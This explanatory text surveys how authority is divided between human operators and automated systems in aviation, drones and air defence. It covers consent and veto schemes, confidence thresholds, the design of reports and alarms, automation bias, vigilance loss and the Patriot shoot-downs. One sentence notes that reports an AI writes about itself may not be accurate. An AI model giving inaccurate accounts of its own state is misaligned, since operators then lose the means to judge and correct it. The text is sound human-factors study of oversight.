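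The Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project used a scheme called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), in which the pilot assigns each task one of six levels.

| PACT level | Name | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | The pilot does the task alone |
| 1 | At call | The computer advises if the pilot asks |
| 2 | Advisory | The computer advises without being asked |
| 3 | In support | The computer advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it |
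| 4 | Direct support | The computer acts unless the pilot revokes the action |
| 5 | Automatic | The computer acts, and the pilot can interrupt it |

At level 3 the computer needs the pilot's approval to act, while at level 4 it acts unless the pilot vetoes the action. While planning a mission, a pilot might put changes of route at level 3 and the release of decoys against missiles at level 4, because decoys may be needed within seconds. The pilot can change these settings in flight, and can also agree beforehand to rules under which the computer changes a level itself, for instance when a new threat appears. The computer then gains authority without a new decision by the pilot, but only in circumstances the pilot has already accepted.

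The hardest case for such a rule is a pilot who can no longer respond. Taylor and colleagues describe a module that estimates the pilot's condition from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and use of the controls, and compares that estimate with what the aircraft is doing. A steep dive with no reaction from the pilot would then justify the highest level. The limit therefore depends on how accurate the estimate is. If the module mistakes a pilot who is concentrating hard for one who has passed out, the computer takes control from the person best placed to fly the aircraft. Taylor and colleagues saw reliable detection as the main thing missing.

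### Consent and exception in experiments

Engineers also call the approval gate *management by consent* and the veto window *management by exception*. In principle, management by consent gives the person more control, but in practice this depends on whether people notice the proposals they should refuse.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents and responded to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained one conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in. The pilots often missed it, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead.

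The conflicts were of the two kinds that *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) had distinguished earlier. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself makes no sense, as with an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect. Pilots did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. In an example Olson gives, when a pilot enters a different runway, some flight computers also delete all the altitude restrictions for the descent, even if the new runway is beside the old one.

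Pilots miss the extra actions because they check the instruments on which they expect to see a change and have no reason to look at the others. Poor feedback from the automation made this worse. Olson's (1999) dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, also links missed conflicts to high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, to low trust in the automation. Telling pilots to be more suspicious of their computers may therefore not help.

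In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had people supervise up to four simulated drones under manual control, consent or exception, and varied how reliable the computer's advice was. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, consent gave the best performance, situational awareness and trust. They count the team's 2004 follow-up as further support for consent, but Cummings and Mitchell report that it found no difference between consent and exception.

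In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell divided 12 people, most of them with military, pilot or drone experience, into four groups of three. The first group had a table of times and targets, and the second had the same information as a coloured timeline. The third had the timeline plus warnings of busy periods ahead and advice on avoiding them. The fourth had the timeline and the automatic firing with veto boxes. Each person did two half-hour sessions, with 7 unexpected events in one and 13 in the other.

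All groups coped in the quieter session. In the busier one, the group with warnings and advice scored significantly lower than the rest, and the veto group did no worse than those with less automation. This result is only loosely comparable with Ruff's, though it seems to contradict it. Cummings and Mitchell treat the advice group as the nearest equivalent to consent, but the computer advised that group about the schedule, and the operators still armed and fired the weapons themselves, so they never had to approve or refuse a proposed shot. Their scores fell mainly because they kept asking for permission to delay attacks, often to avoid busy periods that might never have come.

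The evidence against the veto boxes is also weak. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and the operator then had to keep drones from attacking it. Operators destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. The veto group made more of these mistakes than the two middle groups, which Cummings and Mitchell take as a sign of complacency. But the group with only a table also made more of them, even though it had no automatic firing, and the differences were not statistically significant.

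People can also come to approve a machine's proposals out of habit. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which operators approved attack plans proposed by a group of drones. The plans were usually right, and the operators came to accept them automatically, which led to more strikes on things that were not targets.

These studies do not show that consent is generally safer. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues prefer to match the mechanism to the work. They consider exception effective for shutting down a reactor close to a critical state, where delay is dangerous, but risky in military command, where the situation is uncertain and a wrong action can kill the wrong people. In effect, the choice depends on whether acting or waiting would do less harm if the operator does not respond.

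### Emergencies too short for approval

Sometimes there is too little time even for a veto. An airliner accelerating for take-off has a decision speed, V1. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should brake. Above V1, too little runway remains to stop, and the pilot should take off on the engines that still work. If an engine fails five knots below V1 on an aircraft gaining four knots a second, the pilot has little more than a second to notice the failure, believe it and act.

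The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki analysed this decision in 2000 with a probabilistic model that included false alarms and the chance that the pilot hesitates. He concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say. Well below V1, the pilot should decide, because there is time to judge whether the alarm is real. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the circumstances. Inagaki's argument holds even if the computer's judgement is no better than the pilot's, because the computer is less likely to decide late, and a late decision to brake can be worse than a prompt decision either to brake or to continue.

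A computer that acts without approval can still announce the action. Inagaki and his colleagues proposed adding a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale, at which the computer tells the person what it is about to do and then does it, without allowing a veto. The announcement at least means that the pilot doesn't have to work out why the aircraft has started to brake.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft solves the timing problem differently, by taking control if the pilot does not act in time. According to *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (Arakawa and Yakura, 2022), Parasuraman and colleagues placed this system at level 7 and the older ground-proximity warning, which only tells the pilot to pull up, at level 4. The US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with automatic avoidance in 2014. The computer compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the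 terrain and keeps recalculating the last moment at which an automatic pull-up would still clear the ground. If that moment arrives, it rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and gives control back to the pilot.

The system deliberately acts late. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and if it intervened earlier, it would interrupt them constantly until they switched it off. By the last moment, almost any pilot who was conscious and aware of the ground would already have pulled up. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had blacked out over Arizona. A pilot who is awake can override it, which matters if the map is wrong. De Winter and colleagues cite emergency braking in cars as a similar case of automation that switches itself on and overrides the human when time is short.

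The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya shows the danger of leaving out the override. According to Olson, the copilot accidentally selected a mode for breaking off the landing. The autopilot trimmed the nose up while the pilots pushed it down, and the autopilot's design did not let them overpower it through the controls. They could have disconnected the autopilot, but they did not work out what it was doing. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

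*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes an experiment in which conflict with the machine led operators to persist in what they were doing and narrowed their attention. It seems unwise to rely on a pilot in that state to find the right switch. An override works best if it responds to what the pilot is already doing, such as pulling on the stick.

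### Limits that depend on the machine's confidence

The limits so far depend on the kind of decision or the time available, but a designer can also base them on the program's confidence. The program gives each possible action a probability. If the highest one falls below a threshold, a person or a slower program decides; otherwise, the program acts alone.

Shin and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with a small program that had learned to play a scene from the shooting game Doom by imitating a scripted player, its "teacher". They tested it on 30,385 situations from the teacher's games. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

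| Threshold | Program acts alone | Agreement with teacher when acting alone | Share of all disagreements passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.1% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 95.1% | 97.8% | about 46% |
| 0.9 | 90.8% | 98.4% | about 63% |
| 0.95 | 84.8% | 98.8% | about 74% |
| 0.99 | 63.4% | 99.4% | about 90% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the program sends 9.2% of situations to the second judge, and these contain nearly two thirds of its disagreements with the teacher. About one in four of the situations sent to the judge is a real disagreement, compared with one in 26 of all situations. At a threshold of 0.99, the judge would receive more than a third of all decisions.

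The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the rule for when asking is worthwhile, p was the chance that the machine's proposal is wrong, which is one minus its confidence. With the earlier numbers for the drone, asking becomes worthwhile when confidence drops below about 0.99 over the village and below about 0.90 over open fields.

All this assumes that the program is *well calibrated*, meaning that when its confidence is 0.99, for example, it is right about 99% of the time. Suppose the drone's software reports 0.99 for routes over the village but is right only 95% of the time. It then flies them without asking, at an average cost of 50 per decision, when asking would cost about 26. The operator gets no warning, because the software never asks about the cases in which it is wrongly sure. Underconfidence is easier to notice, because the operator would get many needless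 questions.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Shin and colleagues measured their thresholds only on situations from the teacher's games. When the program played for itself, its mistakes led it into situations that the teacher had rarely met. On decisions made with ammunition left, its agreement with the teacher fell from 98.4% to 88.8%, which means about seven times as many errors. (The match with the 98.4% in the table is a coincidence.) Shin and colleagues did not report how confident the program was in those unfamiliar situations, so it is unknown how many of the extra errors a threshold of 0.9 would have caught.

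A designer can guard against overconfidence in the software by also sending a person a random sample of the decisions above the confidence threshold. If the sample contains more errors than the stated confidence implies, the threshold is letting too many decisions through. The fixed bounds of an operating envelope also help, because they can require a drone to get approval before crossing the village, whatever confidence its software reports.

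## What the machine must report, and when

An operator who has to approve the drone's detour judges it mainly from a report on a screen. If the report doesn't mention the village, the operator may unknowingly send the drone over it. The designer therefore has to decide what each report contains and when it arrives.

### The contents of a report

*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) lists questions that people need to answer before they can judge how far to trust an automated system. They include whether the system works, whether its data are sound, whether it is still within its design limits, and whether its actions will serve the person's goals. A designer can turn such questions into a list of things for the system to report.

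| Item | Example from the drone | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Following the approved route | The operator expects behaviour that belongs to another mode |
| Decision and alternatives | Fly home over the village, or land in the field | The operator takes the only option on the screen for the only one there is |
| Grounds | The headwind, the battery forecast and the flying times | The operator approves a plan that rests on a faulty reading |
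| Confidence | The battery will last 18 to 22 minutes | The operator relies on a guess as if it were a measurement |
| Next step | Turn east at the river | The turn takes the operator by surprise |
| Nearness to the limit | 200 metres from the edge of the corridor | The operator has no time to prepare for a request |
| What awaits the person | A reply about the detour, within four minutes | The drone circles until it can no longer get home |

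A poor report of the detour might read:

> Low battery. Route change required. Accept?

A better report of the same decision would be:

> The drone requests permission to leave the approved route and fly home over the village. The headwind is stronger than forecast, and the battery will last another 18 to 22 minutes. The approved route would take 26 minutes and the village route 14. The drone could instead land in the field, which is 9 minutes away. If you do not reply within 4 minutes, it will fly to the field.

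The short message is accurate, but almost anyone would accept because it doesn't mention the village or the field, and the word "required" suggests there is nothing to decide.

The range in the battery estimate also changes the operator's deadline. The flight takes 14 minutes, so with exactly 20 minutes of power, the operator could take six minutes to reply. But the battery may last only 18 minutes, so the drone has to leave within four. An operator who saw only "20 minutes" and replied after five could leave the drone with 13 minutes of power, one less than it needs.

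### Before, during, after and on request

A report that arrives before the drone acts lets the operator approve, refuse or change the plan, but it interrupts the operator and relies on a forecast that may be wrong. During the action, the operator can compare the forecast with what is happening and take over if they differ. After the action, the operator can only repair any damage and perhaps tighten the limit for the next flight. Reports on request suit details that few people need, such as the wind readings for the past hour, but the operator has to suspect something before asking, which is a weakness of level 8 on the ten-level scale.

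The 2003 edition of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard for its own systems, such as air traffic controllers' displays, gives detailed advice on timing. A warning that automation is about to fail should come early enough for the user to adjust to the extra work. Explanations should start short, with more detail if the user asks. A system that has had nothing to report for a long time should show that it is still monitoring, so the user isn't left with an empty screen. For the drone, a line such as "all normal, checked 5 seconds ago" would be enough.

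The standard also advises against interruptions at critical moments, such as take-off and landing. This can conflict with the advice to warn early. A sensible designer would compare how long the person will stay busy with how long the decision can wait. If the drone's request expires in four minutes and the operator will spend the next 30 seconds landing another drone, the request can wait until the landing is over.

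### Norman's argument about feedback

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that many accidents people blame on too much automation come from too little feedback. He wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting, whose proceedings came out in 1990. One of his cases is the China Airlines 747 that fell after its autopilot had compensated for a failing engine without alerting the crew.

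The crew in a 1987 case was luckier. Their airliner was cruising at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was dropping, even though he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. Fuel was streaming from the wing, and one side was already about 2,000 pounds heavier than the other. The autopilot had been correcting for the difference without alerting anyone.

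The crew technically had the information all along, because this autopilot moves the real control wheel. But nobody noticed the wheel until the second officer spoke up about the fuel. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, and the second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the incident report. A designer can't assume that people know something because it is visible in the cockpit.

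Norman then imagines that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably soon have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain would have been just as far from the controls, but would have known that something was wrong. Norman blames the lack of such a remark, rather than automation itself.

He supports this with an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while approaching an airport on Cape Cod, killing the captain. The first officer had told the captain they were too low and got no answer. The captain may already have been unconscious or dead from a heart attack. But he rarely answered such calls and often flew low, so his silence gave no warning. He was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. When captains in a United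 Airlines simulator study pretended to be incapacitated during an approach, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

Norman's cases show that feedback was missing, but not that the amount of automation was harmless. Pilots who fly by hand feel the growing force in the controls, so less automation would also have supplied the feedback. Norman partly accepts this, and thinks automation should become either less intelligent or more so, because the kind in between can take over a pilot's work but can't keep the pilot informed about it. Because he chose the three cases to illustrate an argument, they also can't show how often poor feedback causes accidents.

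Norman's explanation of why feedback is so often missing is convincing. An autopilot can hold the wings level without reporting anything, so an engineer can build one without thinking about reports. A programmer could easily add a warning for growing force on the wheel or for fuel leaving the wrong tank. It is harder to provide for faults nobody has thought of, and in 1989 Norman saw no general solution. Language models can now describe an unfamiliar reading in plain words, but the reports an AI writes about itself may not be accurate.

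### Modes that nobody noticed

Automation can also surprise people when nothing is broken. Many systems have several *modes*, in which the same setting has different effects. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, and 87 people died. Its autopilot could control the descent by angle or by rate, and pilots set both with the same knob. The most likely explanation is that the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in the other mode, where the setting meant 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as fast as they intended. The display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate.

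Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with cockpit automation, pointed out in the 1990s that newer autopilots sometimes change modes by themselves, for instance on reaching a target altitude. Pilots can therefore end up in the wrong mode by missing a change that nobody in the cockpit ordered, whereas on older equipment they got there through their own actions. The only sign of the change may be a few letters on a display.

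Drawing on Sarter and Woods, the FAA advises that a system should make its current mode clear. It also recommends having as few modes as possible, labelling the rarely used ones plainly ("ENG OUT" for engine failure) and either blocking unsafe modes or warning about them. One of its examples is the original version of STARS, a system for air traffic controllers. Its full and emergency service levels had different status codes and different ways of using the mouse, so controllers would have had to learn a second interface and remember it in an emergency.

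In the 1990s, Charles Billings, a physician who researched aviation safety at NASA, stated the general principle that people must be involved to command a system, and must be informed to be involved. The FAA cites him for many of its rules. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and the 2003 edition uses both for reports.

| What the system reports | Wording |
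|---|---|
| That the automation has failed | shall |
| Malfunctions, possible failures and declining performance | shall |
| An immediate response to a user's command | shall |
| Its mode, intent, function and output | should |
| That a problem is beyond a decision aid's ability | should |
| That data are missing, unreliable or from a backup source | should |
| How certain an analysis is, and why | should |
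| The data behind a conclusion, on display or within reach | should |

The standard's requirements mostly cover breakdowns, while its provisions on reporting normal reasoning are mostly recommendations. A failure alert would not have helped at Strasbourg, because the autopilot was doing what its settings called for. One broad requirement, also based partly on Billings, comes closer to covering such a case: people and intelligent machines working together shall know each other's intent. *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) is a later edition, which the FAA has approved for all its departments.

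### Describing the situation or recommending an action

A drone could report "headwind of 15 metres a second, battery for 20 minutes" and let the operator choose the route, or it could tell the operator to "fly home over the village". The FAA advises that decision aids give people data for their own judgements instead of commands to carry out. Two experiments compared these approaches.

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft with the help of an automated aid. Some received status information about the aircraft, some a recommendation, and some both. The three kinds of help worked about equally well when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, a recommendation did more harm than status information.

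Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested how 27 pilots handled ice building up on an aircraft's wings or tail. The pilot has to know where the ice is, because a wing stall and a tail stall need opposite responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where ice was forming, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Each flew 20 simulated approaches. Both displays helped when they were right. When they were wrong, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and the drop was larger with the command display than with the status display. Wrong information also did more harm when the kind of icing was unfamiliar.

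Both experiments were small, but the result makes sense. An operator who reads "headwind of 15 metres a second" may notice on camera that chimney smoke is rising straight up, and conclude that the wind sensor is faulty. An operator who reads only "Fly home over the village" has nothing to compare with the smoke. Status information can still mislead, since pilots with a wrong status display also did worse than those without one.

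Describing the situation helps less when time is short. A pilot seconds from the ground needs the words "pull up" because there is no time to interpret a map of the terrain. A description also helps less when the aid is more reliable, because there are fewer errors for people to catch. When people have minutes to decide and the aid is sometimes wrong, the designer can show the situation first, with the recommendation beside it. The FAA advises making automated and other cues equally prominent, so that people look for evidence against a recommendation as well as for it. This may reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence.

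### Three levels of transparency

If people can see the reasons for a recommendation, they may be able to tell when it is wrong. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides what an interface can show about an autonomous agent into three levels. The model comes from the US Army Research Laboratory and builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next.

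| Level | What the interface shows | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed action | Heading home, proposes the village route |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints on it | The approved route takes longer than the battery will last |
| 3 | The predicted outcome and its uncertainty | Home with 4 to 8 minutes of power left |

Endsley's levels build on one another, but people don't always need all three levels of transparency. Someone in a hurry may decide well enough from the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the machine's reasoning.

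According to Chen and colleagues, more transparency should make people trust an unreliable agent less. The aim is for people to accept good proposals and overrule bad ones.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the idea with people who directed several kinds of unmanned vehicles. Each person completed three blocks of eight missions. For each mission, an agent proposed a preferred plan and a second choice. Participants also received outside information, such as intelligence and the commander's intent, which made the preferred plan wrong in three missions of every block. The interface showed only the plans in one block, added the agent's reasons in another, and added its reasons and uncertainty in the remaining one.

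*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research group, reports how often participants accepted the machine's preferred plan when it was right. They accepted it 87% of the time when the machine gave its reasons, and 89% when it also gave its uncertainty. Giving reasons had improved the rate by 11%, while adding uncertainty improved it by only 2%.

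Someone who accepted every plan would score 100% on this measure, so it shows only that reasons kept people from rejecting good plans. Mercado and colleagues also report that overall performance and trust both rose with transparency. The rise in trust is harder to interpret because the agent was wrong equally often in every block. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, people had cause to trust it more only if they had learned from the reports when to trust it.

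More surprisingly, neither workload nor response time increased. Chen and colleagues had expected extra information to mean extra work, and earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but increased workload and slowed responses. Perhaps people who see the reasons for a plan put less effort into working them out themselves.

Bhaskara's review covers five sets of experiments, including this one, and finds much the same for workload and response time. Showing the agent's reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes made it worse. The results for trust and ease of use were inconsistent. Only one experiment measured situation awareness, which improved when the interface showed reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty.

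In one of these experiments, an agent advised people guiding a convoy through a city. The middle version of its message gave a reason for changing the route, such as dense fog in the area. The fullest version also included when the agent had received the news, for example an hour ago. This addition seems to have made the advice ambiguous, because the fog could have lifted since then and people had no way to find out.

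Reports should still include some uncertainty. The messages in these experiments often expressed it in a form that was hard to use. Mercado and colleagues' interface included statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", which give neither a direction nor a size. With the drone's range of 18 to 22 minutes, by contrast, the operator knows to reply two minutes sooner. A designer could reasonably include uncertainty when it might change the decision or the deadline, and leave the rest for people who ask.

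*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also found that greater transparency need not increase the operator's workload, and that showing uncertainty did not raise trust further. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports that transparency improved trust in a robot only when the robot was collecting or filtering information. People also rated an unreliable robot as less intelligent and less safe than a reliable one. Good reports can help people work around a machine's errors, but it is better to fix the errors.

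### False alarms and floods of messages

Alarms are the most familiar reports, and people often learn to ignore them. In the earlier comparison of people and machines as failure detectors, the machine misses 5% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal flights. If one flight in a thousand has a failure, 100,000 flights produce 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. Only about one alarm in 54 is real, even though the machine catches 95% of failures.

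The designer can make the alarm less sensitive. Suppose it then raises a false alarm on 0.5% of normal flights but misses 20 of the 100 failures, up from 5. About one alarm in seven is now real, so people have more reason to respond. The FAA asks designers to weigh this trade-off, because people tend to ignore, distrust or switch off alarms that are usually false. It also recommends telling users that false alarms are inevitable when the event is rare. A display could also show how likely each alarm is to be real.

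True alarms can also cause trouble if there are too many. Norman complained that each instrument had its own threshold and its own buzzer, so a single fault could set off several buzzers. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, more than 100 alarms went off within the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The FAA recommends that a warning system identify the first alarm in a series, since it often points to the cause. It also recommends queuing messages and not repeating information the user already has. The drone's headwind might trigger separate warnings about speed, arrival time and battery, which would be easier to act on as one message that lists them under "headwind".

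Software that filters its reports can leave out the wrong thing, as at level 9 of the scale. A compromise is to keep minor messages off the main screen but easy to open, with a count of how many are waiting.

Three Mile Island also shows why a report should distinguish an order from its result. A light in the control room went out when the control system ordered a relief valve to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, but it had stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The drone's report could mislead people in the same way if "detour started" appears as soon as the software sends the order to turn. The message should appear only after the position readings confirm the turn, or else read "turn ordered, not yet confirmed".

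### Records for later

A live report has to be short enough for someone to read in time to act, but a stored record can hold far more because investigators can spend weeks studying it. The FAA recommends that users of a decision aid be able to print the data and rules it used, the hypotheses it tested and the contents of its screens.

The screens matter because the drone's calculations alone would not show what the operator knew. If the drone crashes in the village, investigators will want to know whether the operator saw the range for the battery or only "Accept?". Comparing the screens with the calculations also lets them check whether the reports were accurate. Records from many flights can reveal alarms that are nearly always false, or requests that operators approve within a second and probably don't read.

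Records are useful even when nothing terrible happens. Norman knew about the fuel leak because a member of the crew described it in a voluntary report to NASA. Such reports contain only what people noticed and chose to write down. A recording of the control wheel's position could also have shown when the wheel began to turn and how long it took any of the three people sitting in front of it to notice.

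## Whether operators can use the control they are given

Even with an approval gate and a clear report, an operator can stop a bad detour only by recognising that it is bad. The rule for when asking is worthwhile used an invented figure (h = 0.6) for the share of errors that the person catches. Psychologists have measured similar shares since the 1940s. The results depend heavily on how often the machine is wrong, what else the person is doing and how much of the reasoning the machine has already done.

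### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed contacts late in their watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. Now and then it jumped two steps, and they had to respond. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each half hour after that.

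This decline is called *vigilance loss*. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a review for the US Army of how automation affects air defence crews, also puts the limit at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people. Designers sometimes ask operators to keep a log to stay alert, but people can fill it in without thinking about what the entries mean.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

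As the drone's software improves, the operator may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. At an error rate of 1%, the approval gate's benefits only just matched its drawbacks when h was 0.6. If h drops to 0.5 because errors have become rarer, the drawbacks outweigh the benefits.

People are worse at catching a machine's failures when they have other work to do. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of these when the system's reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People who only had to watch the engine caught nearly all of them. So people missed most of the faults because they had other work to do while the machine behaved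 consistently, as someone supervising four drones does.

### Believing the aid over the gauges

Vigilance loss explains why people overlook a signal, but people also follow a machine when they have the right information in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) is the standard demonstration of this automation bias. Students did a simulated flying task using gauges, and half of them also had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. They knew that the gauges were always right but the computer could be wrong.

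On six occasions, the computer failed to report a real event. Students with the computer responded to 59% of these events, while students with only the gauges responded to 97%. On six other occasions, the computer wrongly recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time.

An operator who follows 65% of wrong proposals has an h of 0.35, and at that value the benefits of the gate over the village would barely outweigh its drawbacks.

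Professionals can also trust a machine's false warning. Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine readings were normal. The pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, about two thirds remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. Operators may therefore give sincere but false answers when a designer asks how carefully they check the machine.

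Adding a second person doesn't reliably help either. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the computer had not flagged.

### Taking over when the machine stops

The out-of-the-loop problem appears when automation fails and a person has to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by having people choose routes for a car, with an expert system whose role ranged from none to full control. When the system failed and people had to choose unaided, those who had been watching full automation took longer to decide than those who had been choosing for themselves.

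Endsley and Kiris also tested what people knew about the situation. People under full automation noticed individual facts about as well as the others did, but understood less of what the facts meant. They had looked at the right things without having to do anything with them. Intermediate levels of automation reduced understanding less, so they looked like a good compromise.

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied the same question with telerobots, the machines for which Sheridan and Verplank had devised their levels. People supervised a simulated robot that handled hazardous material at several levels of automation, and they sometimes had to take over from it. More automation improved routine work and made it feel easier, but it also made people less aware of what the robot was doing, and they performed worse when they took over.

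### Eighteen experiments together

Experiments of this kind are small and sometimes contradict each other. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, and three colleagues, including Wickens, combined 18 of them. They ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how consistently each result rose or fell with that rank. A correlation of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

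| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. They found no intermediate level of automation that gave people the benefits without the drawbacks, which is evidence against the compromise that Endsley and Kiris had suggested.

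The costs rose most sharply between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues explain that people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation, and they still have that understanding when the machine stops.

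The evidence for the −0.90 is weaker than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Onnasch's laboratory. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysis used only the order of the results, and a designer cannot use it to estimate how much a given step would reduce performance.

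Jamieson and Skraaning reported in 2020 that they had not found the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens after a failure. It is therefore unclear whether the trade-off is as strong in trained crews with procedures and colleagues as it is in students working alone.

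If the boundary is real, the approval gate puts the operator on the wrong side of it. Nothing happens without the operator's consent, but the software has already chosen the detour. To keep the operator on the right side, the software would show the places the drone can still reach, with flying times and battery forecasts, and let the operator pick one.

That takes longer, and an operator with four drones may not have the time. A reasonable compromise is to let the software choose routes over open fields, where a mistake does little harm, and have the operator choose whenever a route crosses a village. This would keep the operator in practice at the decisions that matter most. For systems that nobody will ever need to operate by hand, such as the airbag, the effect is no reason to limit automation.

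### The Patriot batteries in 2003

All three problems arose with trained soldiers in the two Patriot shoot-downs in the Iraq war. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot system since the late 1970s and investigated the incidents for the Army. As he explains in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the operator must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator vetoes the shot in time.

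The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly anything friendly flies. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and its crews were initially instructed not to use the automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used that mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about this reliance on the automatic mode, but it had no effect.

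On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew's equipment sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

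The symbol was wrong because the software identified such missiles partly by their flight path, and its criteria, broad enough to cover models from all over the world, also fitted a Tornado coming in to land. The aircraft's answering device had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit did not always display. Patriot could also have checked for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes into this battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

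The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry gives about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. They may be timing different parts of the same event. Cummings and colleagues give 15 seconds, but for vetoing Patriot engagements in general. Even a full minute would have been a short time for the crew to doubt the symbol, find another source and get an answer from it.

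The best decision was probably to wait, since the Ministry of Defence concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misidentified aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training and procedures did not reflect this. The developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and never tested whether they could.

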